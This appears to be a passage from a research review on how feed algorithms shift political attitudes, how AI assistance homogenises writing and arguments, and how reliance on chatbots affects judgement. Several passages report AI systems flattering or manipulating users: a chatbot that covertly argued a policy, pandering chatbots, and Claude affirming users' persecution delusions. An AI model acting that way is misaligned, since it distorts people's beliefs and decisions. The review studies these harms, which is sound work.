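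### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta on three experiments that each lasted three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. In a separate experiment, they removed reshared posts. In the experiment reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 23,377 Facebook users were shown about a third less content from sources that shared their politics.

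All three changes affected what people saw. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but also more political and untrustworthy content. People also used the platforms less. Yet none of the experiments had a detectable effect on political attitudes. The team that reduced content from like-minded sources checked eight measures, including belief in false claims, opinions of the candidates and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

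However, Meta altered Facebook's ranking while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Whether or not they knew about them, they were comparing the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period.

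Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have shown 59. Undoing a 24% fall would raise that to 78 and shrink the gap from 41% to 22%. This correction is rough, because the study began weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It suggests that Facebook's usual ranking still filtered out some untrustworthy content, but less than the study implied.

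The emergency changes matter less for the finding about attitudes, though they still weaken it. If Facebook's usual algorithm makes people more hostile and the emergency version did so less, switching off the emergency version would have had a smaller effect than switching off the usual one. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers who ran the study stand by their results and had warned against reading too much into them.

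Researchers were still arguing about Meta's role in late 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but rejected the accusation that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the original papers' failure to mention the emergency changes raised fundamental questions about the data. Both sides may have a point, since academics can control their own analysis and still depend on a company to tell them when its algorithm changes.

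### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this problem by changing X's feed inside users' browsers. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts counted as hostile if they expressed at least four of these attitudes, and such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

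Participants used their feeds as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added about 11 a day to other people's. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8).

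Each change of two degrees is small on a 100-point scale, though it sounds larger when Piccardi and colleagues compare it to at least three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure whether the change lasted. Short surveys inside the feed had also found effects on anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey.

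A longer experiment found effects of a similar size. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the 2024 election. On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Two rankings had larger effects on polarisation, reducing it by 0.042 and 0.044 SD. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added articles from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics.

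None of the rankings had a clear effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more per day on X, so a platform could make its feed less divisive without necessarily losing much business. But users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the ranking that added news. Reading articles they did not ask for may make people less hostile even if they don't enjoy the articles.

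### Switching X's algorithm on

Piccardi and Stray tested feeds that researchers had designed, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own. In the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, the team paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

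| Change in the share of people who ... | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
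| followed a conservative account on X | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Every change in the last column is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). That is more than three times the effect of the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks. The conservative shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other party.

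The algorithm increased the number of conservative posts in people's feeds by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%. It also cut posts from news organisations by 58% and increased posts from political activists by 27%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes, and it does not show that Musk, who had bought the platform the year before, wanted a conservative slant. Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

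### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. Suppose X recommends a landlords' campaigner to the renter and she follows him. If she later returns to a chronological feed, his posts will still appear in it. In the experiment, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

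This might explain why Meta's users didn't change their views when they lost the ranked feed, since they kept the friends and pages they had collected while using it. It remains a hypothesis for Facebook, where nobody ran the opposite test of giving people a ranked feed. On X, people who chose the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways the study didn't measure.

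The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political news was a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, whereas about half the posts in Gauthier's sample of X feeds were political. Reordering a feed that contains little politics is unlikely to change anyone's political attitudes. The results also depend on what researchers measured. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that people may change their minds about a current event within weeks. Loyalty to a party may take much longer to shift.

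Short experiments could miss effects that build up over years. But Stray's participants had altered feeds for months and changed about as little as Piccardi's did in a week, which is some evidence that effects don't build up steadily. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams changed feeds in different ways and Stray's extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

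A trial on individuals also cannot show how a whole network would respond. Suppose a new ranking cuts the audience for angry posts by 30%. If a platform tests it on one user in a thousand, an angry writer loses 0.03% of his readers and carries on as before. If the platform applies it to everyone, he loses 30% and has a strong reason to change his tone. Politicians and journalists might do the same, and their calmer posts would reach people on other platforms too. Stray and colleagues expect such responses to make a less divisive ranking more effective than their trial suggests. For the same reason, trials may underestimate the harm from a ranking that rewards anger. But writers could also weaken a new ranking by finding a form of provocation that the software doesn't recognise.

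### What an owner could do on purpose

Facebook's emergency measures show how quickly an owner can change the political content of a feed. The public knows what 12 of the 63 measures did from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, stopped on 30 November, started again after the attack and stopped again at the end of January. It also demoted posts that its software rated as likely to be hate speech or incitement, and the higher the estimated probability, the further it demoted them. Another measure, which removed groups less than 21 days old from recommendations, was still in place as far as Jackson knew in 2024.

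Meta used these tools to reduce the risk of violence and false claims about an election. A company could use the same tools to hide posts about a strike or an opposition candidate. It would only need a different list of keywords. Users would have trouble noticing, because a demoted post stays online and its author may think that nobody liked it. Three-quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though they knew they were in an experiment.

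Publishing the code makes some abuses easier to catch. In January 2026, Musk promised to release X's code every month with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Readers could spot a line that boosted one party's politicians. But X now ranks posts with a model based on Grok instead of rules written by engineers, and reading the code would not reveal a preference that the model had learned from its training data. In May 2026, X also released a trained model, so researchers can feed it posts from different parties and compare the scores, though only X can confirm that its live feed works the same way.

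Nobody has measured how far an owner could move opinion by slanting a feed as heavily as possible. The effect might be well above 0.12 SD, since the slant in Gauthier's experiment was moderate. But a feed full of one party's posts would be easy to recognise, and some users would leave.

### TikTok's new owners

In April 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. Reuters says about 200 million Americans use TikTok. Officials feared that China's government could obtain users' data and control the algorithm to slant their feeds. The law let the president decide whether a deal was good enough.

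A new joint venture took over TikTok in the United States on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that the venture is independent of ByteDance and is retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. It bases both conclusions on a letter from the venture's general counsel.

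ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, according to the website Legis1. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years ago. In May 2026, Senator Ed Markey complained to the venture's president that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation (Markey (2026), in *Letter to TikTok USDS*).

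If the venture works as its lawyer describes, the Chinese government will find it harder to influence what Americans see. But the new owners can now change the ranking themselves, and users are no better able than before to check what the owners do with it.

### Has recommendation already shifted elections?

None of these experiments found that ranking changed how people voted. The closest evidence comes from *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), an experiment with 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers picked some of them at random to switch off their accounts during the last six weeks before the vote. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance. Even a clear result would not have isolated the algorithm's effect, because people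 who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements.

The X experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a ranking algorithm could affect an election. Suppose a fifth of voters used X regularly and the algorithm made all of them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable. That opinion would become 1.1 points more common in the whole electorate. If one in ten of the people who changed their minds also changed their vote, the election result would move by about 0.1 points. The one in ten is a guess, and may be too high because the algorithm did not change which party people identified with.

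A shift of that size could decide a very close election, so Sahoo's claim may be true of some election, but it has not been established. The experiments give little support to the idea that feeds routinely decide elections, though they cannot rule out that feeds have larger effects by influencing what politicians and other users choose to post.

A platform could test for those effects by introducing a new ranking algorithm in some regions months before others and letting independent researchers compare posts and votes across the regions. But if the new ranking changed how people voted, the company would have influenced a real election by running the test.

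## Does using the same models make writing and ideas more alike?

More and more people write with AI. If most residents used the same few chatbots to draft their letters about the rent cap, the letters might resemble one another even before a platform owner's algorithm ranked them. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenisation.

The letters could become alike in style, with the same tidy paragraphs and favourite words, or in ideas, with the same few arguments on each side. Their writers could also come to share values, for example by all judging every housing policy by its cost. One kind of sameness can occur without the others, since two people can make opposite arguments in the same style.

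### How researchers measure variety

To measure how alike a set of texts is, researchers usually start with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the similarity of every pair of texts, on a scale where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction and values near 0 mean the texts have almost nothing in common. The average over all pairs is the measure for the set. Another method is to score each text on some quality and measure how widely the scores vary.

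Scores can show how each text in a set might improve while the set becomes less varied. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays and had GPT-5 score the originals and the rewrites. One score, from 1 to 5, was for cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect. The table shows the results when they told the model only to improve each essay.

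| Essays, grouped by original cohesion | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 2.09 | 4.07 |
| Middle third | 2.92 | 4.09 |
| Strongest third | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Average distance between the groups | 0.93 | 0.03 |

A teacher who marked the essays one at a time would see the improvement but not the loss of variety. The group averages exaggerate that loss, because essays within each group still differed. Across individual essays, the standard deviation fell by about half, from 0.47 to 0.22. There is also little reason to regret the loss, since few readers want variety that comes from badly connected essays.

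The essays came to differ more, however, in how many viewpoints they considered. Their depth of argument became more uniform after the vague request, but more varied when the instructions asked for a stronger argument and replies to objections. The effect of AI on variety therefore depends on the request as well as the model. No students took part in the rewriting, though, and an AI judge may miss differences that a teacher would notice.

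### Stories and metaphors

An early experiment also found that AI helped individual writers but made their stories less diverse as a group. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, whether the story could become a published book) by 9.0%, and the least creative writers gained the most.

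However, stories by people with access to one AI-generated idea were 0.87 points closer to the average of their group, on a 100-point similarity scale. That is about 11% of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better but readers get a narrower range of stories.

Later experiments suggest this loss is avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the exercise with plots from ten AI personas. Its results suggest that the problem may come from giving everyone the same assistant in the same form. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI models or both developed stories over many rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but lost variety, while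 the mixed networks gained variety and finished with the most.

Using different companies' chatbots may also do little to preserve variety in writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

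Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using the original team's data, they found that answers to the same request typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They still found some convergence after allowing for this. Pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

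Rivers appeared in 90% of the metaphors about time that models wrote for Jiang and colleagues. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to show whether people would do so less often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid participants, but discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

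Studies of other tasks have compared models with people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to humans and many models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the humans'. In one such test, the task is to list ten words that are as different from each other as possible. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon and colleagues in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. Switching chatbots would therefore probably restore only part of the lost variety.

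### Arguments about public questions

For politics, a narrower range of arguments matters more than a narrower range of metaphors. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by models from five companies. They counted a main argument as unique if nobody else in the same group made substantially the same one. By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the obsession, but only two of the nine human writers did.

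The gap probably overstates what a real public debate would lose. The newspaper invited its writers, and an editor staging a debate presumably looks for people who disagree. Letters from ordinary residents would repeat one another far more. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's output to one representative argument before the comparison, which removed any less typical arguments the model had produced.

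They found a smaller but still large gap among essays that shared a main argument, where the editor's choice of opposing views matters less. In these essays, 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to cite specific examples, such as a particular hurricane or a separated bicycle lane, while the models tended to cite general principles. On yes-or-no questions, the models also took a strong position less often, in 63% of their essays compared with 76% of the human ones.

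Asking the models for varied answers raised the share of unique arguments considerably, to between 45% and 82% depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments the human writers made, and many of the arguments it added matched nothing in the human essays. Some of those may have been good, since the study measured variety and not quality.

Training may partly explain why models make similar arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human preferences, and all six tended to rate essays with common arguments higher than those with rare ones. If developers use such evaluators in post-training, they may unintentionally teach models to avoid unusual arguments.

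### Writing with a chatbot's help

Most people who write with AI contribute something of their own, which might preserve their ideas. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. About half of the 55 had it write little or none of their text, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The rest relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

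However, the study randomized only access to the chatbot. People chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The rise in neutral essays could therefore reflect who relied on AI as well as how AI changed their writing.

A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' small revisions had taken the essays in different directions, but the models made larger changes that took them in a common direction, even when asked only to correct grammar.

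Some edits changed what the writer meant. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. A version of Claude, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. The test measured the edits the models proposed, and a careful writer would reject one like this, so real essays would change less if writers checked the edits.

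### Western style and borrowed words

A shared assistant could also erase differences between cultures. In a 2025 study cited by Abdulhai and colleagues, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI suggestions moved people's writing towards Western styles and removed cultural nuance. For example, an Indian writer describing a festival might accept a suggested sentence that explains it as a foreign newspaper would. Even if the sentence were clear and correct, her readers would learn less about how the festival looks to someone who celebrates it.

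AI-favoured words have also become more common in speech. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Yakura and colleagues on unscripted academic podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words typical of it more often than Yakura's team estimated they would have without it. Some speakers may have picked up these words from other people, without using a chatbot themselves.

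Such borrowing can be brief. Kosch and colleagues examined 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Authors may have started deleting it because it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, or newer models may use it less. But "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026. The spread of a new word is also weak evidence of homogenisation, because people who start using "delve" may keep all their old words.

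### Changes that began before chatbots

Academic writing was already changing when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two models to guess authors' native languages from the English summaries of their papers. They tested them on 1,200 papers about language technology, divided equally among three periods and eight groups of authors, with British and American English counted separately. The better model was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% of the time for papers from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

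Most of this decline came between the first period and the middle one (2016 to 2022). The further decline after 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance, but with 400 papers per period, Utami and Sasano could easily have missed a real fall of a few percentage points. They link the earlier change to the much better machine translation that Google introduced in 2016. But they chose the periods in advance, so they can't show that the change began in that year.

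Their results suggest that chatbots don't explain the whole change, but AI still could, since the new translation software also relied on neural networks. They also found that when recent language models rewrote the papers, the traces of native languages weakened more than they had between the periods. Chatbots could therefore take the change further if more authors let them rewrite whole texts. Chinese and French authors did not follow the trend, while British authors became much harder to tell from Americans.

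The evidence from CHI papers is similarly mixed. The vocabulary of a typical paper became more varied after 2023, which Kosch and colleagues count as evidence against homogenisation. But each paper could use a wider range of words even if all the papers used the same ones. Kosch and colleagues also measured convergence more directly, using the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began before authors could have used ChatGPT, and ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

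Published papers show much less convergence than the experiments do. Authors may edit AI text heavily, or use it only for passages where originality doesn't matter. Most of the experiments have also tested only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

### When writers and a model adapt to each other

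Over many years, people may learn from a model's style while the model learns from theirs. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this process mathematically. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as the share of sentences that are short. After each use of the assistant, a writer's style changes as follows:

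new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the long run she settles at a mixture of her preferred style and the assistant's, regardless of α.

Suppose a tenant prefers 80% short sentences and a landlord prefers 20%. Both have a λ of 0.5, and the assistant starts at 60%. The table shows each writer's final share of short sentences under different arrangements.

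| Assistant | Tenant | Landlord | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Shared, retrained on both writers' texts | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Personal, learning half from its user and half from both writers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Personal, learning only from its user | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared assistant moves both writers towards a different middle but leaves the gap between them unchanged. Personalisation widens the gap again. If ρ is the share of an assistant's new learning that comes from its own user, the final gap is the original gap times (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). In a simulation of 100 writers whose tendency to conform varied, full personalisation left three times as much variety as no personalisation.

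Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why writers would conform. Let *b* be the benefit of prose that readers find familiar, *c* the cost of not sounding like oneself, and θ the value of standing out. In the simplest case, where all writers have the same values and *b* is more than 2θ, each writer chooses the first of these levels, while the second would be best for the group:

λ chosen = (*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*)

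λ best for everyone = (*b* − 2θ)/(*b* − 2θ + *c*)

If *b* is 3 and the other two are 1, writers choose 0.67 when 0.5 would be better. They conform too much because each ignores how her distinctive style helps others stand out. This is the social dilemma Doshi and Hauser described, and it disappears if nobody values standing out.

The model shows how convergence could happen but doesn't predict how much there will be, because Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit it to real writing. It also treats each writer's tendency to conform as fixed, whereas the decline in the use of "delve" suggests that people may move away from a style once they recognise it. Finally, the model covers only style. An assistant that also learned each user's opinions would preserve differences between people partly by telling them what they already believed, as the chatbots in the pandering audit did.

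### Which kind of sameness would limit political freedom?

Sameness of style threatens political freedom the least. People can disagree fiercely in standard prose, and a tenant who writes poor English may get a fairer hearing if a chatbot corrects her letter. More is lost when a way of writing expresses membership of a minority, but even then people can keep their own style, provided that schools, employers and officials don't penalise them for it.

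Sameness of ideas matters more than sameness of writing, because voters can't choose a policy that nobody has proposed. The main concern is whether rare arguments survive, which average similarity measures poorly. When Kim and colleagues asked all five models for varied answers and pooled the results, the models reproduced 98% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 68% of those made by one writer. An argument made by one person can still win if someone publishes it and others take it up. The danger would be greatest if people relied on chatbots both to think of options and to sort the public's replies, because an unusual proposal could then be lost at either stage.

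Sameness of values could be the most serious kind. If everyone absorbed one developer's idea of fairness, people might argue about many policies without ever questioning the standard they were using to judge them. Yet some shared values, such as tolerance of opponents, protect political freedom. The harm would come from shared values that people had not examined and could no longer easily reject.

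None of these studies measured whether AI makes people's values more alike. The closest evidence is about the standards scientists apply to one another's work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each had received one review that detection software classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-written. Scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher on average. These reviews gave less weight to clarity and importance, and more to whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale.

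Reviewers who delegate their reviews to a chatbot may be more lenient anyway, which could explain some of the difference in scores but would less easily explain the different criteria. The chatbot's standards could affect which papers the conference accepted even if those reviewers hadn't changed their own views about what makes good science. Similarly, a council that used one model to assess residents' letters could apply a single set of values to all of them, however much the residents still disagreed.

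## Does reliance on AI weaken people's own judgement and sense of self?

Residents' own judgement is more at risk when they consult a chatbot themselves than when a council uses one to read their letters, but the risk depends largely on what they ask it to do. A renter might ask for information, such as how much rents have risen. She might give it a task, such as turning her notes into a letter. Or she might ask whether a rent cap is fair and adopt the answer as her opinion.

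*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets three conditions for offloading a belief onto an AI system. The person must hold the belief because of the system's output, act on it or reason from it, and keep doing so after the conversation ends. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and he starts shopping there. Other people come to see him as posh, and eventually he sees himself that way too. Months later, a friend mentions that Aldi is cheaper and that most of their friends go there. If he had asked only for a list of local shops and their prices, he would have used the chatbot for the search but made the decision himself.

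Beliefs matter more than a choice of supermarket because they affect one another. Someone who adopts a chatbot's idea of what makes a rent fair may later apply it to wages and taxes. The paper does not measure how often this happens, and people have always picked up beliefs from friends, teachers and newspapers without checking them. But millions of people now consult the same few chatbots, so an update to one model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

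### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

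Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest. A chatbot might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might get the facts right but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners and send one that misstates her position. Losing a skill is not by itself this kind of harm, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants.

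Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In moderate and severe cases, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred.

| What might be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
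|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 a day would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on society and culture and under 1% on software. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

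Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, and rarely by making things up. It told some people that technical glitches and coincidences proved someone was persecuting them. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, and most of these users still believed they were being persecuted when the conversation ended.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they had come back to express regret. People may find it easier to notice that a message doesn't sound like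 them than that a belief is false.

Potential for distortion also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect changes in Claude, in the kinds of people who leave ratings, or in their willingness to discuss their troubles.

The researchers saw each logged conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a user later talked to a sensible friend, or regretted a decision without telling Claude. They probably missed many cases for that reason. They also could not tell what the user would have believed without Claude. Someone who already feared a conspiracy might have found encouragement elsewhere.

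### Skill and persistence

People who stop practising a skill may also lose the ability to check an AI system's answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with American adults. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them the correct answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided. Participants lost no money for wrong answers or skipped problems.

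| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group | Solved unaided: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak students in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the unaided group and only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI help reduces people's performance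 immediately afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them give up.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who worked alone. This suggests that hints do less harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

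The AI group may have missed a chance to learn rather than lost an ability. Anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, so people working alone could learn from their mistakes, while people who copied correct answers had no such chance. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted even a day. Liu and colleagues cite a classroom trial in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor did less harm.

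Many other studies are cross-sectional, meaning they survey people at one point in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one of 666 people, in which heavier AI users rated themselves lower on critical thinking habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another, in which 319 office workers and other professionals reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI.

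AI use might explain these results, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more often, and an exhausting job could lead someone both to use AI and to think less carefully. A worker might also sensibly check less when the task is easy and the tool is reliable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that such studies do not establish that anyone's skills have declined.

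The Safety Report cites a study which found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after their clinics introduced it. The study is better evidence of a decline than a single survey because it measured the same skill at different times. However, it did not assign clinicians to AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the fall.

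### Why chatbots flatter people

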